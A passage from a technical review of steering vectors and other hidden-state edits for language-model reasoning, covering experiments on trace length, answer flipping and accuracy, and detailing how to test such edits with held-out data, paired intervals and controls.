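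A second experiment, closer to ordinary use, added the vector from the first token onward at a strength of 0.1 for every model and dataset. Traces became 15.2% shorter for Olmo, 8.4% for Qwen and 20.0% for the DeepSeek model. Average accuracy fell by 2.3, 0.4 and 1.2 points respectively, and Olmo's accuracy on the AIME 2026 competition fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered much of the lost accuracy but eliminated at least half of the shortening.

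Appending a sentence that confidently restated the answer was more likely than adding the vector at one token to make each of the three models stop reasoning soon afterwards. The vector was better at suppressing backtracking words.

### Building a direction from edited explanations

The vectors described so far are averages over labelled examples. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) instead specifies the desired change in words. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained so that the first describes a hidden state in English and the second turns a description back into a hidden state.

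Vitenko took one correct trace by Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, and found 35 paragraph breaks followed by a paragraph that opened with a doubt marker such as "Wait". The autoencoder described the hidden state at each break, and each description ended with a prediction of the text to come. Vitenko replaced that prediction with a fixed passage saying that the derivation would continue. The second model converted the original and edited descriptions into hidden states. Vitenko scaled the difference between each pair of states to the same length, then averaged the differences to get the direction.

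The edit adds this direction at layer 20 of 28, at every paragraph break in the reasoning after token 256. The added vector is as long as the hidden state itself. Vitenko chose the strength and the delay on separate development questions, which makes the results below a stricter test than many in this field:

| Test set | Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy change, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
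| GSM8K (1,319 problems) | VERS | 45.8% | −0.82 (−1.42 to −0.21) |
| GSM8K | Prompt asking for concision | 34.9% | −0.09 (−0.83 to +0.63) |
| MATH-500 (500 harder problems) | VERS | 31.3% | −3.05 (−4.40 to −1.70) |
| MATH-500 | Difference of means | 20.1% | −1.45 (−2.60 to −0.35) |
| MATH-500 | Prompt asking for concision | 23.9% | −1.75 (−3.05 to −0.45) |

VERS also removed about 90% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt. Random directions of the same size made the MATH-500 traces 5% to 8% longer, so disturbing the hidden states does not by itself explain the shortening. The vector clearly controls the style of the reasoning, but its usefulness is less clear because a sentence in the prompt achieves much of the same reduction in length. On the 322 GSM8K problems that were harder for the model, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.64 points, and accuracy with VERS was 2.80 points lower than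 with the prompt.

Subtracting the direction at a quarter of the strength nearly doubled the doubt paragraphs per trace, from 28.7 to 53.2, without a clear change in accuracy. Vitenko also built a separate direction by editing the descriptions to predict doubt, but it did not reliably increase doubt in full traces.

Linear maps transferred the vector to larger Qwen3 models. With its strength tuned for each model, the vector cut token use on MATH problems by 30% to 35%, even in a model with 235 billion parameters, far larger than most in this literature. But on 128 competition problems, accuracy fell at every size, by 7.0 points for the smallest model and 3.2 to 5.6 points for the others.

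A likely reason is that the vector suppresses necessary checks along with unnecessary ones. In 1,000 unsteered traces, only 1.8% of the episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% left a right answer unchanged. Vitenko tried building the direction from the unnecessary checks alone, but it was almost identical to one built from the useful checks (cosine similarity of at least 0.98). Switching the edit off wherever a probe predicted a useful check gave no better accuracy than skipping breaks at random, and it reduced the token saving from 29.5% to 20.1%.

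### Students of the steered model

Vitenko then tested whether a model could learn the shorter style and keep it without the edit. Qwen3-8B wrote traces with and without steering for 6,268 MATH training questions. One copy of the model, the steered-trace student, trained with LoRA on the shortest correct steered trace for each question. Another trained on the shortest correct unsteered traces. The changes in accuracy, in points, were:

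| Version of Qwen3-8B | 1,000 mixed problems (95% interval) | 400 hard problems (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Steered during generation | −0.02 (−0.50 to +0.45) | −0.31 (−1.31 to +0.69) |
| Student of steered traces | −0.85 (−1.35 to −0.35) | −1.44 (−2.44 to −0.44) |
| Student of unsteered traces | −0.52 (−1.03 to −0.07) | −0.88 (−1.81 to 0.00) |

The student trained on steered traces used 33.2% fewer tokens on the mixed problems and 28.7% fewer on the hard ones, without any edit. It also lost more accuracy than the steered model that had written its training data. Much of this loss could come from training itself or from the choice of the shortest traces, rather than from steering, because the student trained on unsteered traces also lost accuracy while shortening its traces by only 0.2% and 2.1%.

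The comparison with the steered model is rough because that model ran in different software with its own baseline, and Vitenko treats its figures only as a diagnostic. Each student also had just one training run, and the intervals don't capture how much a second run would differ.

### Flipping an answer

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used the recipe to change models' answers. Five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters reasoned through yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. The vector is the average hidden state at the last prompt token, before any reasoning, for questions the model went on to answer "yes", minus the same average for "no". A probe along this direction usually predicted the final answer, but it did worst on logic puzzles, where the models relied most on written reasoning.

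Cox and colleagues then added or subtracted the answer vector at every generated token. As a control, they used a random vector of the same length at a right angle to it. The answer vector flipped answers more often than the control for every model and task, and the gap was clearest in the two largest models.

The control is essential because a strong enough push in any direction ruins the reasoning. The model then guesses, which flips its answer to a yes-or-no question about half the time. Consistent with this, the control's flip rate leveled off near 50%.

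In one case, adding the "yes" vector led the model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and then to conclude that a sentence about him was plausible. In other cases, the written facts stayed correct but the conclusion no longer followed from them. The vector is also added at the tokens that state the answer, so it may partly bias the answer directly. It can't work just by promoting the letter A or B, because the order of the options was random.

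The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. Cox and colleagues had little success steering the one they tried, but *Therefore I am. I Think* reports flipping many tool-call decisions in two reasoning models, using 100 held-out examples in each direction. At the highest steering strength, Qwen3-4B dropped 49% of its tool calls on one benchmark and made a call in 62% of the cases where it previously had not. For GLM-Z1-9B, the rates were 11% and 21% on that benchmark but 58% and 79% on another. A vector for an unrelated true-or-false decision flipped no decisions.

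The tool-call study also edited the prompt tokens, which may have made its vector more effective. The tasks differ too, so we can't tell from this contrast how easily reasoning models can be steered.

These experiments show that steering can change a model's answer, but not that it can improve accuracy. Cox and colleagues steered the model only on questions it had answered correctly, so every successful flip produced a wrong answer.

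### Gains in accuracy

Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, tried to improve accuracy directly. They contrasted hidden states from solved examples with states from failed examples or strings of random characters, and added the resulting vector at the middle layer. Their main results use the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most, instead of the mean difference.

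Mistral-7B-Instruct solved more GSM8K problems with a negative multiplier. The sign means little, since a principal component can point either way. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The unedited model added 2 and ½ and answered 2.5. With a multiplier of −2.6, the model wrote that half of 2 is 1 bolt, then correctly answered 3.

The GSM8K result comes from free generation, but the evidence is weak. Højer and colleagues show the gain only in a plot, where accuracy jumps up and down as the strength changes, and they tried the different strengths on the test problems themselves. The best of many noisy results will usually beat the unedited model, even if the vector does nothing useful. A vector from a simple deduction task raised GSM8K accuracy by almost the same amount. They take this as evidence of a general reasoning direction, but checking that would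 require a comparison with a random vector of the same size. On the other two tasks, they compared the scores of possible answers, so those results don't concern reasoning traces.

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the hidden state at the last prompt token over questions that need reasoning, such as GSM8K problems, and subtracted the average over questions that need recall, such as factual trivia. In Llama3-8B, a question's position along the resulting direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question required.

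Hong and colleagues report that steering along the direction improves performance on reasoning tasks. The correlation adds little support for that claim, because a direction can separate arithmetic from trivia without separating good arithmetic from bad, and a gain in accuracy would require the second distinction.

### Where one direction may be enough

The case for adding a single direction is strongest when the aim is to change how a model reasons, such as whether it checks again. That choice recurs throughout a trace and means much the same thing in algebra as in a logic puzzle, so the same vector can suit every problem. The vector only has to trigger backtracking, which the reasoning model can already do. Because the residual stream carries the addition forward, editing one layer can be enough.

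A single direction can also correspond to an answer that means the same thing across questions, such as "implausible" or "call a tool". But a fixed vector cannot lead the model to 28 on Mia's problem and to 490 on George's.

The right correction usually depends on the mistake, but a fixed vector can raise accuracy if many errors share a cause, such as skipping a step or stopping too soon. The robe problem may be an example. Averaging states from right and wrong solutions may not produce a vector that captures such a cause. Training a single-layer vector on the model's own results is a more direct way to look for one.

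## Testing an edit on held-out generation

Højer and colleagues tried different strengths for their steering vector on the test problems. In a held-out generation test, the experimenter instead makes every choice before running the edited model on any test problem.

### From building the edit to scoring it

For an edit meant to raise accuracy on word problems, a sound test could go like this:

1. Divide the problems into a building set, a tuning set and a test set. Split by problem, not by trace or token. If the model wrote ten traces for Mia's pens, all ten belong in the same set, along with any reworded copies of the problem.
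2. Build the edit from the building set alone, whether that means averaging hidden states or training.
3. Use the tuning set to choose the layer, the strength and the tokens to edit. Choose any stopping point here too, such as when to end training or when to switch the edit off during a trace.
4. Freeze all of this, including the prompt, the token limit and the program that extracts the final answer.
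5. Let the model write freely on the test set, once with the edit and once without, in the same software and with the same settings. If it samples tokens at random, repeat both runs with several seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws).
6. Compare the two outputs problem by problem, and report the difference with an interval that covers variation between problems and between seeds.

The interval in step 6 is often too narrow when repeated samples are treated as independent. With ten answers to each of 50 problems, the ten answers to one problem tend to succeed or fail together. The bootstrap accounts for this by drawing 50 problems at random with replacement, keeping all ten answers for each, and recomputing the gain. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the recomputed gains is the interval. A trained edit also needs more than one training run, because results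 may vary between runs.

### How many problems a test needs

For an accuracy of p on n problems, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 60% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 13.6 points with 50 problems and 4.3 points with 500. A model that scores 60% on 50 problems could have a true accuracy from about 46% to 74%. If the edited and unedited models were tested on different problems, the margin for the difference between their scores would be about 19 points with 50 problems each and 6 with 500.

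Running both on the same problems narrows the margin. Suppose 500 problems give these results:

| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model right | 285 | 15 |
| Unedited model wrong | 35 | 165 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 64%. A hard problem is hard for both versions, so the 450 problems with the same outcome cancel out and only the 50 that changed matter. If b problems turned right and c turned wrong, the margin for the gain is

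1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The margin here is 2.7 points, so the interval runs from 1.3 to 6.7 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated widens the margin to 6.0 points, so the interval includes zero.

Pairing helps less when an edit changes many answers in both directions. If 120 answers had changed from wrong to right and 100 from right to wrong, the gain would still be 4 points, but with a margin of error of 5.8 points. Steering vectors often have uneven effects, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). A vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Random sampling adds noise, since even the unedited model changes some answers between runs. Averaging over several seeds reduces this noise.

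All these margins assume that the experimenter tests only one edit. Suppose an edit has no real effect on accuracy at any layer, but someone tries it at each of 30 layers on the same 50 test problems and reports the best result. If each version changes a tenth of the answers, for better or worse at random, the measured gain at a single layer has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The largest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about two standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer will show a gain of about 9 points by chance. With 500 problems, the false gain is still about 3 points. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, which makes the inflation somewhat smaller in practice. Choosing the layer on a tuning set removes this bias from the test score, but the choice may still be poor, given how unstable the best layer was in Tai's splits.

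### What each control rules out

An interval shows whether an effect is larger than chance would produce. It says nothing about the cause. Each of these controls rules out one explanation, provided that the control fails to reproduce the effect:

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Norm-matched random direction | Any disturbance of this size has the same effect |
| Edit from another problem | Any natural hidden state or vector would do, whatever its content |
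| Reversed sign | The vector works equally well whichever way it points |
| Plain prompt or prefix with the same aim | Changing the input would work just as well |
| Checks for broken or repetitive text | The score changed only because the model stopped, or started, giving usable answers |

The test should add several random directions at the same layer and tokens as the real vector, because a single one may have an unusual effect by luck. A purely random vector may also be too easy to beat, because real hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a more realistic control, shuffling the labelled examples into two random groups and computing a difference of means as usual.

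Swapping in an edit from another problem works for patches and other edits that depend on the input. For a fixed vector, the closest equivalent is swapping in a vector built for an unrelated task.

The effect of reversing the vector is easy to interpret when the target is a behaviour such as backtracking, which should become rarer. Accuracy is harder to interpret, because both signs may lower the accuracy of a model that already works well. If both signs improve accuracy by the same amount, the direction of the vector is probably not the reason.

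The comparison with a prompt is fair only if the experimenter also tunes the prompt on the tuning set. For one vector trained by reinforcement learning, a one-word prefix reproduces most of the gain.

The basic checks for broken text are output length, the share of traces that hit the token limit, the share with no readable answer, and the frequency of repeated phrases. Someone should also read a random sample of the traces.

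### How a bias can pass for better logic

An edit can beat a random direction just by pushing the model toward one answer. For example, suppose a test has 80 invalid arguments and 20 valid ones, and the unedited model correctly labels 48 of the invalid arguments and 18 of the valid ones, for an accuracy of 66%. An edited model that answers "invalid" every time would score 80%.

| Test set | Unedited model | Always "invalid" |
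|---|---|---|
| 80 invalid, 20 valid | 66% | 80% |
| 50 invalid, 50 valid | 75% | 50% |

On the one-sided test, the edit appears to add 14 points, though the model's answer no longer depends on the argument. A larger test would make this gain more misleading, because with 500 arguments in the same proportions, the paired interval would run from about 8 to 20 points and the gain would look well established. Reporting the two kinds of argument separately fixes the problem by showing that accuracy rose from 60% to 100% on the invalid arguments and fell from 90% to zero on the valid ones.

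### Cross-Rule Transfer

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) found a steering vector that came close to doing this. In their task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, writes some reasoning, and labels the pair "entailment" or "contradiction". For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got 99.7% of 11,427 entailments right and none of 4,957 contradictions.

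Yuan and Vlachos computed the difference between the mean hidden states for contradictions that the model labelled correctly, with worked examples in the prompt, and contradictions that it got wrong. The two groups differ in the label the model wrote as well as in whether it was correct, so the vector almost certainly contains the difference between the labels. Adding it at layer 13 of 16 raised accuracy on contradictions to 100%. Accuracy on entailments did not fall, but only because Yuan and Vlachos did not add the vector for them.

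Their audit, called Cross-Rule Transfer, applies the vector where the model doesn't need it:

1. Find rules that the unedited model already handles with at least 95% accuracy.
2. Apply the edit to every problem that uses these rules.
3. Measure the loss in accuracy and count how many errors consist of the label that the edit was meant to restore. McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that turned wrong with the number that turned right, shows whether the loss could be chance.
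4. If accuracy stays at 95% or more, classify the edit as a repair. If it drops and most of the errors are the restored label, classify the edit as a label bias.

Accuracy on 500 entailments fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 wrong answers were "contradiction". Five random samples of problems gave nearly the same result, and the drop is too large to be due to chance. A vector built from failures on MNLI, a standard collection of more natural sentence pairs, also reduced accuracy to 35.4% on problems the model had handled well.

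The controls support a diagnosis of label bias. Adding a constant to the scores of the label tokens gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other datasets. More tellingly, applying the vector only at the label token recovered all the contradictions, while applying it only during the written reasoning recovered none.

Random vectors of the same length did not change the answers, so this edit would have passed the most common control in the field. But a vector from shuffled examples also corrected the answers to all the contradictions. This is probably because random groups still differ slightly in how many of each label they contain, and rescaling the vector to full length magnifies the difference.

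Such a change can leave overall accuracy the same. On 100 problems about family relations, the vector switched all of Llama's answers from "entailment" to "contradiction". This corrected 50 answers and made the other 50 wrong, so accuracy stayed at 50%.

On the same problems, steering raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy from 0% to 100%. Before steering, the model had given no readable labels. Yuan and Vlachos attribute the jump to the vector forcing a label that happened to be correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because the steered model used both labels and the problems were split evenly between them. Perhaps the model could already solve the problems, and the vector stopped it from rambling until it ran out of tokens.

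The evidence is narrower than the general warning that Yuan and Vlachos draw from it. Only the small Llama model received a valid audit, because the Qwen model scored 45.2% on the entailments before steering, far below the threshold. Their claim that no strength fixes the contradictions without damaging the entailments also conflicts with their table for the vector without the switch, which shows 100% accuracy at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and 68.3% at the chosen strength of 1.5. The table's unsteered score matches the score on the mixed set of entailments and contradictions. If the table is right, the model could already distinguish the two and needed only a slight shift in its preference between the labels, and the audit detected steering that was too strong.

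The audit is also better at exposing a bias than at confirming a repair, because an edit that does nothing would pass step 4. A real repair also has to fix the failing rules, without anyone specifying which problems those rules apply to.

### Prompts as the baseline to beat

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the first large direct comparison between hidden-state edits, prompting and fine-tuning. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and had two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters follow everyday instructions while working the concept into the reply. For each concept, five instructions served to choose the steering strength and five others to test it. Another language model rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

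3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is zero, so is the score. A fluent reply about the bridge that ignores the instruction therefore earns nothing.

| Method | What it changes | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | Input | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, the low-rank form of ReFT | Hidden states, trained | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | Weights | 0.676 |
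| LoRA | Weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained direction | Hidden states, trained | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Hidden states, computed | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Hidden states, from a dictionary of directions | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues rank prompting first, fine-tuning second and representation methods last, counting LoReFT as fine-tuning. The results show a large gap between trained and simply computed edits. They don't show that editing hidden states is inherently worse than changing weights, because LoReFT edits hidden states without changing the weights. The prompt's lead also depended on the model. At layer 10 of the smaller model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and the prompt 0.698, while on the larger model the prompt scored above 1.

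The task in AxBench is to insert a concept into a reply of at most 128 tokens. This task has no correct answer, so AxBench cannot show which method improves reasoning.

Later work has narrowed the gap. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trains its edits on preferences and comes significantly closer to prompting on four sizes of Gemma. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks hidden states down into a large dictionary of directions, and how well it steers depends heavily on which direction is chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose directions with a better method and scored close to LoRA, though still below prompting. They also found that the judging model gave a zero to some replies that clearly covered the concept.

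Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied how a steering prompt changes hidden states. The prompt changes them strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas the usual steering vector is applied at the same strength everywhere. They trained edits that set the strength for each token, and the best versions compare favourably with prompting on AxBench.

Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including this one, on the same two Gemma models and also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics and safety. Every hidden-state edit that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also caused more side effects overall. Heyman and Vandeputte's edit did express the concept more strongly than the prompt, so the two studies are compatible. The comparison included mathematics only to check whether steering damaged it.

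A survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), found contrary evidence. Across 24 papers that compared a hidden-state method with prompting, the hidden-state method steered better in 75% of cases. Researchers who propose a steering method have little incentive to write the best possible prompt, which may explain some of that advantage. AxBench's choice of concepts may also contribute to the difference in results. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the concepts as often fine-grained, and notes that the test instructions were sampled rather than designed for each concept.

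### New problems, datasets, tasks and models

A random split of one dataset tests only whether an edit transfers to new problems from that dataset. A new dataset also changes the wording, the difficulty and the proportion of each answer, and a change in proportions can distort a comparison on its own. For example, Yuan and Vlachos's unedited Llama model scored between 50% and 99% on six parts of the same benchmark. The model called almost everything an entailment, so its scores presumably just reflect the share of entailments in each part, though Yuan and Vlachos interpret the low scores as a failure to generalise to new names and pairs.

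Vectors can also pick up features of the dataset they come from. *RepBench* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) built hidden-state representations of 16 properties and tested whether these could be matched correctly. Pooling three datasets on each side of the match, instead of using one, raised the rate of correct matches from 20.6% to 33.9%, with gains on all 12 models. The test measures recognition, not steering, but the result is a good reason to build a vector from several sources.

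Transfer to a new type of task is a stronger result. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) fits a vector on mathematics and applies it to programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The score is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in eight attempts:

| Model | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 16.13% | 18.77% |
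| Qwen3-4B-Base | 30.47% | 33.47% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 5.74% | 8.20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.35% | 20.89% |

All four gains are positive, which is encouraging. With eight attempts, however, a vector can also raise the score merely by making the attempts more varied.

A vector usually can't be used directly in a new model, because the two models' hidden states differ in length and meaning. A learned linear map can transfer it, as in Vitenko's experiments. A successful transfer doesn't prove that the vector improves reasoning, because Yuan and Vlachos transferred their Llama vector to a Qwen model the same way and reached 96.6% accuracy with a vector they regard as a label bias.

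More often, researchers repeat the recipe on each model. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, did this for up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested two ways of replacing the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A task vector is a hidden state from a prompt with examples, inserted at one layer of a run without them. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, added at one layer. The 11 tasks were simple ones, such as naming an antonym, a capital city or a translation. The table gives the percentage of combinations of model and task in which the vector recovered a given part of the accuracy achieved with five examples:

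| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues used the best layer for each combination and tested function vectors on only 50 word pairs per task. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer.

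They also tested DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers instead of editing hidden states. It raised Llama 1 7B's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 26% to 32%. Most other models gained nothing, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. The original study of DoLa had used only Llama 1 models.

None of these tasks involves a reasoning trace, so the failure rates may not carry over to the vectors that change backtracking or length. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, number of heads, vocabulary and other features, and found no pattern that explained which models could be steered, so for now each new model needs its own test.

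## When readable information does not steer the output

A probe can often predict from hidden states whether a trace will end in the right answer. But in several studies from 2026, adding directions that predicted success to the hidden states didn't lead to more right answers.

A linear probe gives a hidden state h the score w·h + b, and training chooses the weights w so that traces with right answers score high. Adding a·w to h, with a positive, always raises this score, by a(w·w). The effect on p, the chance that the model goes on to answer correctly, is a separate matter. For a small edit it is roughly

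change in p ≈ a(w·g)

where g is the gradient of p, the direction in which a small change to h raises p fastest. Nothing in the probe's training makes w·g positive. Suppose the probe scores well because it detects easy problems. Adding w then makes the hidden state of a hard problem resemble that of an easy one, but the problem is as hard as before.

### Predicting success from the first 48 tokens

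*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested both reading and steering on Ouro-RLTT, a looped transformer with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times on each token. The main task used synthetic logic questions, in which the model must decide from some facts and if–then rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

Kirin trained a probe to predict from the first 48 tokens of each answer whether the final answer would be right, leaving out answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probe reached 0.758 on 412 held-out answers, 45 of them wrong, while the model's own token probabilities reached only 0.515.

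This result looked less impressive on a second set of 1,164 harder questions. The token probabilities and six facts about the question, such as the number of proof steps, reached 0.681 without the hidden states. The hidden states alone reached 0.683, and all of these combined reached 0.734. Adding the hidden states therefore improved the score by 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation. In 73 held-out pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, but a simple classifier given only the words did just as well, at 75%. Among all 237 such pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 76% of the time when the wrong answer came earlier in its trace than the right answer did in its own, and 52% otherwise. Kirin describes this as consistent with the model hurrying towards some wrong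 answers.

These results come from the fourth version of the paper, which corrects several errors in Kirin's earlier work on the model. Some training examples had come from the same source items as test examples, so the probes had already seen part of the test. One ranking probe scored 66.9% when 195 source items had examples in both the training and test sets, and 62.7% when there was no overlap. Another probe, which compares two answers, had learned to prefer whichever came first, and the better answer always came first in testing. Earlier versions also described one probe as reading only text from before the answer, but Kirin later found that 56% of the answers in one set had already stated the correct conclusion in that text.

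### Seven ways of choosing a direction

For the steering experiments, Kirin chose the edit in seven ways. Three of them used adapters, small trained functions that compute the edit.

| Direction | Held-out sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a probe | 6 tasks per setting | Outputs changed, success did not improve |
| Difference of means, successful minus unsuccessful answers | 6 tasks per setting | Same |
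| Weights of a probe, rescaled to a larger size | 6 tasks | Same |
| Gradient of a probe's score | 18 scored rows | No better than a random direction |
| Adapter derived from a classifier | 42 scored rows | No reliable effect |
| Adapter trained on forced text | 8 tasks | Raised the right answer's score on forced text, no effect in free generation |
| Adapter trained by reinforcement learning | 12 tasks, 4 answers each | 47.9% success, against 45.8% with a random direction and 43.8% with no edit |

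The last adapter's training objective was the closest to the actual goal. Kirin trained it with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes outputs more likely if they earned a high reward. The reward rose during training, but on the 12 held-out tasks the three success rates correspond to 23, 22 and 21 right answers out of 48. The adapter changed the outcome of two tasks, while the random direction changed five.

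With 48 answers per condition, the margin of error for a difference between two success rates is about 20 percentage points, even if the four answers to each task are treated as independent, so a useful gain of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. The other samples are smaller or not much larger.

The edits were also tiny. Kirin applied them only at the last prompt token, with a strength of at most 0.02. For a direction of length 1, this changes the entries of the hidden state by about 0.0003 on average (root mean square), while the rescaled directions reached 0.016. The effect lasted about 32 tokens, but answers could be several hundred tokens long. Kirin checked that an edit of zero strength reproduced the normal output exactly and that stronger edits had larger effects, so the software seems to have worked.

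The directions came from older probes in Kirin's earlier work, some of which contained the errors above, rather than from the 48-token probe. Kirin therefore limits the negative result to the methods, strengths and sample sizes tested. Others can't repeat the whole experiment because the weights of Ouro-RLTT are not public.

Kirin's best guess is that the model's training never linked these directions to success, so further training would have to create the link. In a small experiment, Kirin trained LoRA weights to link adding a fixed direction with right answers and subtracting it with wrong ones, then trained a second copy with the signs shuffled. On 90 new questions, adding the direction changed the success rate by +0.8 points in the first copy (interval −3.6 to +5.0) and by −1.1 points in the second. Even without the direction, the two copies did 9.4 and 7.2 points worse at the task than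 before this training. Training lasted only 147 steps, so the result is weak evidence against the guess.

### Larger tests in medicine and arithmetic

Sample size is less of a problem in two other studies. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The model attempted each training question ten times. If at least six attempts were right, Liu labelled nearly all the wrong attempts "overthinking". The label means only that the model usually gets the question right, not that overthinking caused the error.

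A probe on the last token of the finished trace distinguished overthinking failures from other failures with 71.6% accuracy. This is modest, because labelling every failure "other" would score 66.7%. The probe correctly classified 34% of the overthinking traces and 90% of the other failures. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of these two rates, was 62.3%, although the abstract gives it as 71.6%. Distinguishing overthinking traces from correct ones was easier, at 81.5%.

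Liu then tested 29 fixed linear edits, most of them on all 1,273 test questions. The table shows a selection, along with two edits of other kinds:

| Edit | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Vector for the type of failure, one layer | −0.2 (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4) |
| Same, three layers | +0.2 |
| Same, five layers | −1.6 |
| Vectors built from the last prompt token | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Vector shared by all types of failure | −12.1 |
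| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Trained nonlinear edit | +2.8 |

None of the fixed vectors produced a reliable gain. Nine edits on a Qwen model of similar size changed accuracy by −0.9 to +0.8 points. The abstract describes all 29 Llama edits as having almost no effect, but some variants from the same families lowered accuracy by several points.

These edits clearly affected the output. At the main strength, the vector was about 17% as long as the hidden state. When Liu reran three conditions and kept the full text, 38% to 56% of the answers changed. The new answers were skewed towards one option letter, similar to the bias Yuan and Vlachos found with labels. With the overthinking vector and the shared vector, at least twice as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

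Erasing the overthinking direction corrected 131 wrong answers and made 177 correct ones wrong. Ten random directions, erased in the same way on 300 questions, changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average, so the damage was specific to the overthinking direction. Liu attributes the damage to entanglement. By one measure, 88% of the overthinking vector lies along a direction that all the types of failure share, and Liu's explanation is that this shared direction also carries something the model needs for the task. Liu also allows that the model may need the overthinking direction itself to reason correctly.

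The exception in the table is a small neural network that computes the edit from the hidden state at one layer. Liu trained it to move overthinking states towards the average correct state. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong (p = 0.025). Input-dependent edits could have a real advantage, but the unedited model's accuracy varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs, a difference larger than the gain. The result needs repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

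Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, chose a task where software can check every intermediate step. The model gets six numbers and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, one solution is 10 × 50 = 500, then 500 − 75 = 425. Some steps lead to a dead end, and the model then has to go back to an earlier set of numbers. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters from scratch on traces of such searches, so the test problems can't have been in training data they didn't know about.

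Probes predicted better than chance, even early in the trace, whether the final answer would be right. By the end, their AUROC was about 0.94 on a test set of 16,114 traces. The researchers built steering vectors from probe weights, from differences of means, and by direct optimisation, which adjusts a vector until it makes a correct final answer more likely on forced text. They chose the settings on validation problems, then compared free generation with and without the edit.

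In the tests on attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers. A difference-of-means vector corrected 5 and spoiled 4, and an optimised vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3. Editing along probe directions at all 22 heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Editing the residual stream or the MLP outputs gave no consistent gain either. In a separate test on 512 problems, editing before every arithmetic step changed more answers, but mainly for the worse.

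Training can produce a useful vector, even though the optimised vector failed. Vectors trained by reinforcement learning on the model's own output have raised accuracy in larger models, whereas the optimised vector was trained without scoring the text that the edited model generated by itself.

### One vector, used in three ways

*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* offers a sharper contrast, because a vector that ruined full solutions helped in two other uses. To build it, the researchers had each model attempt 512 maths problems four times. One group contained the attempts that reached the right answer within a token budget. The other contained all the rest, including right answers that took too long. The direction d is the difference between the groups' average hidden states, with every state scaled to length 1 before averaging and the result scaled to length 1 as well. The edit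 is

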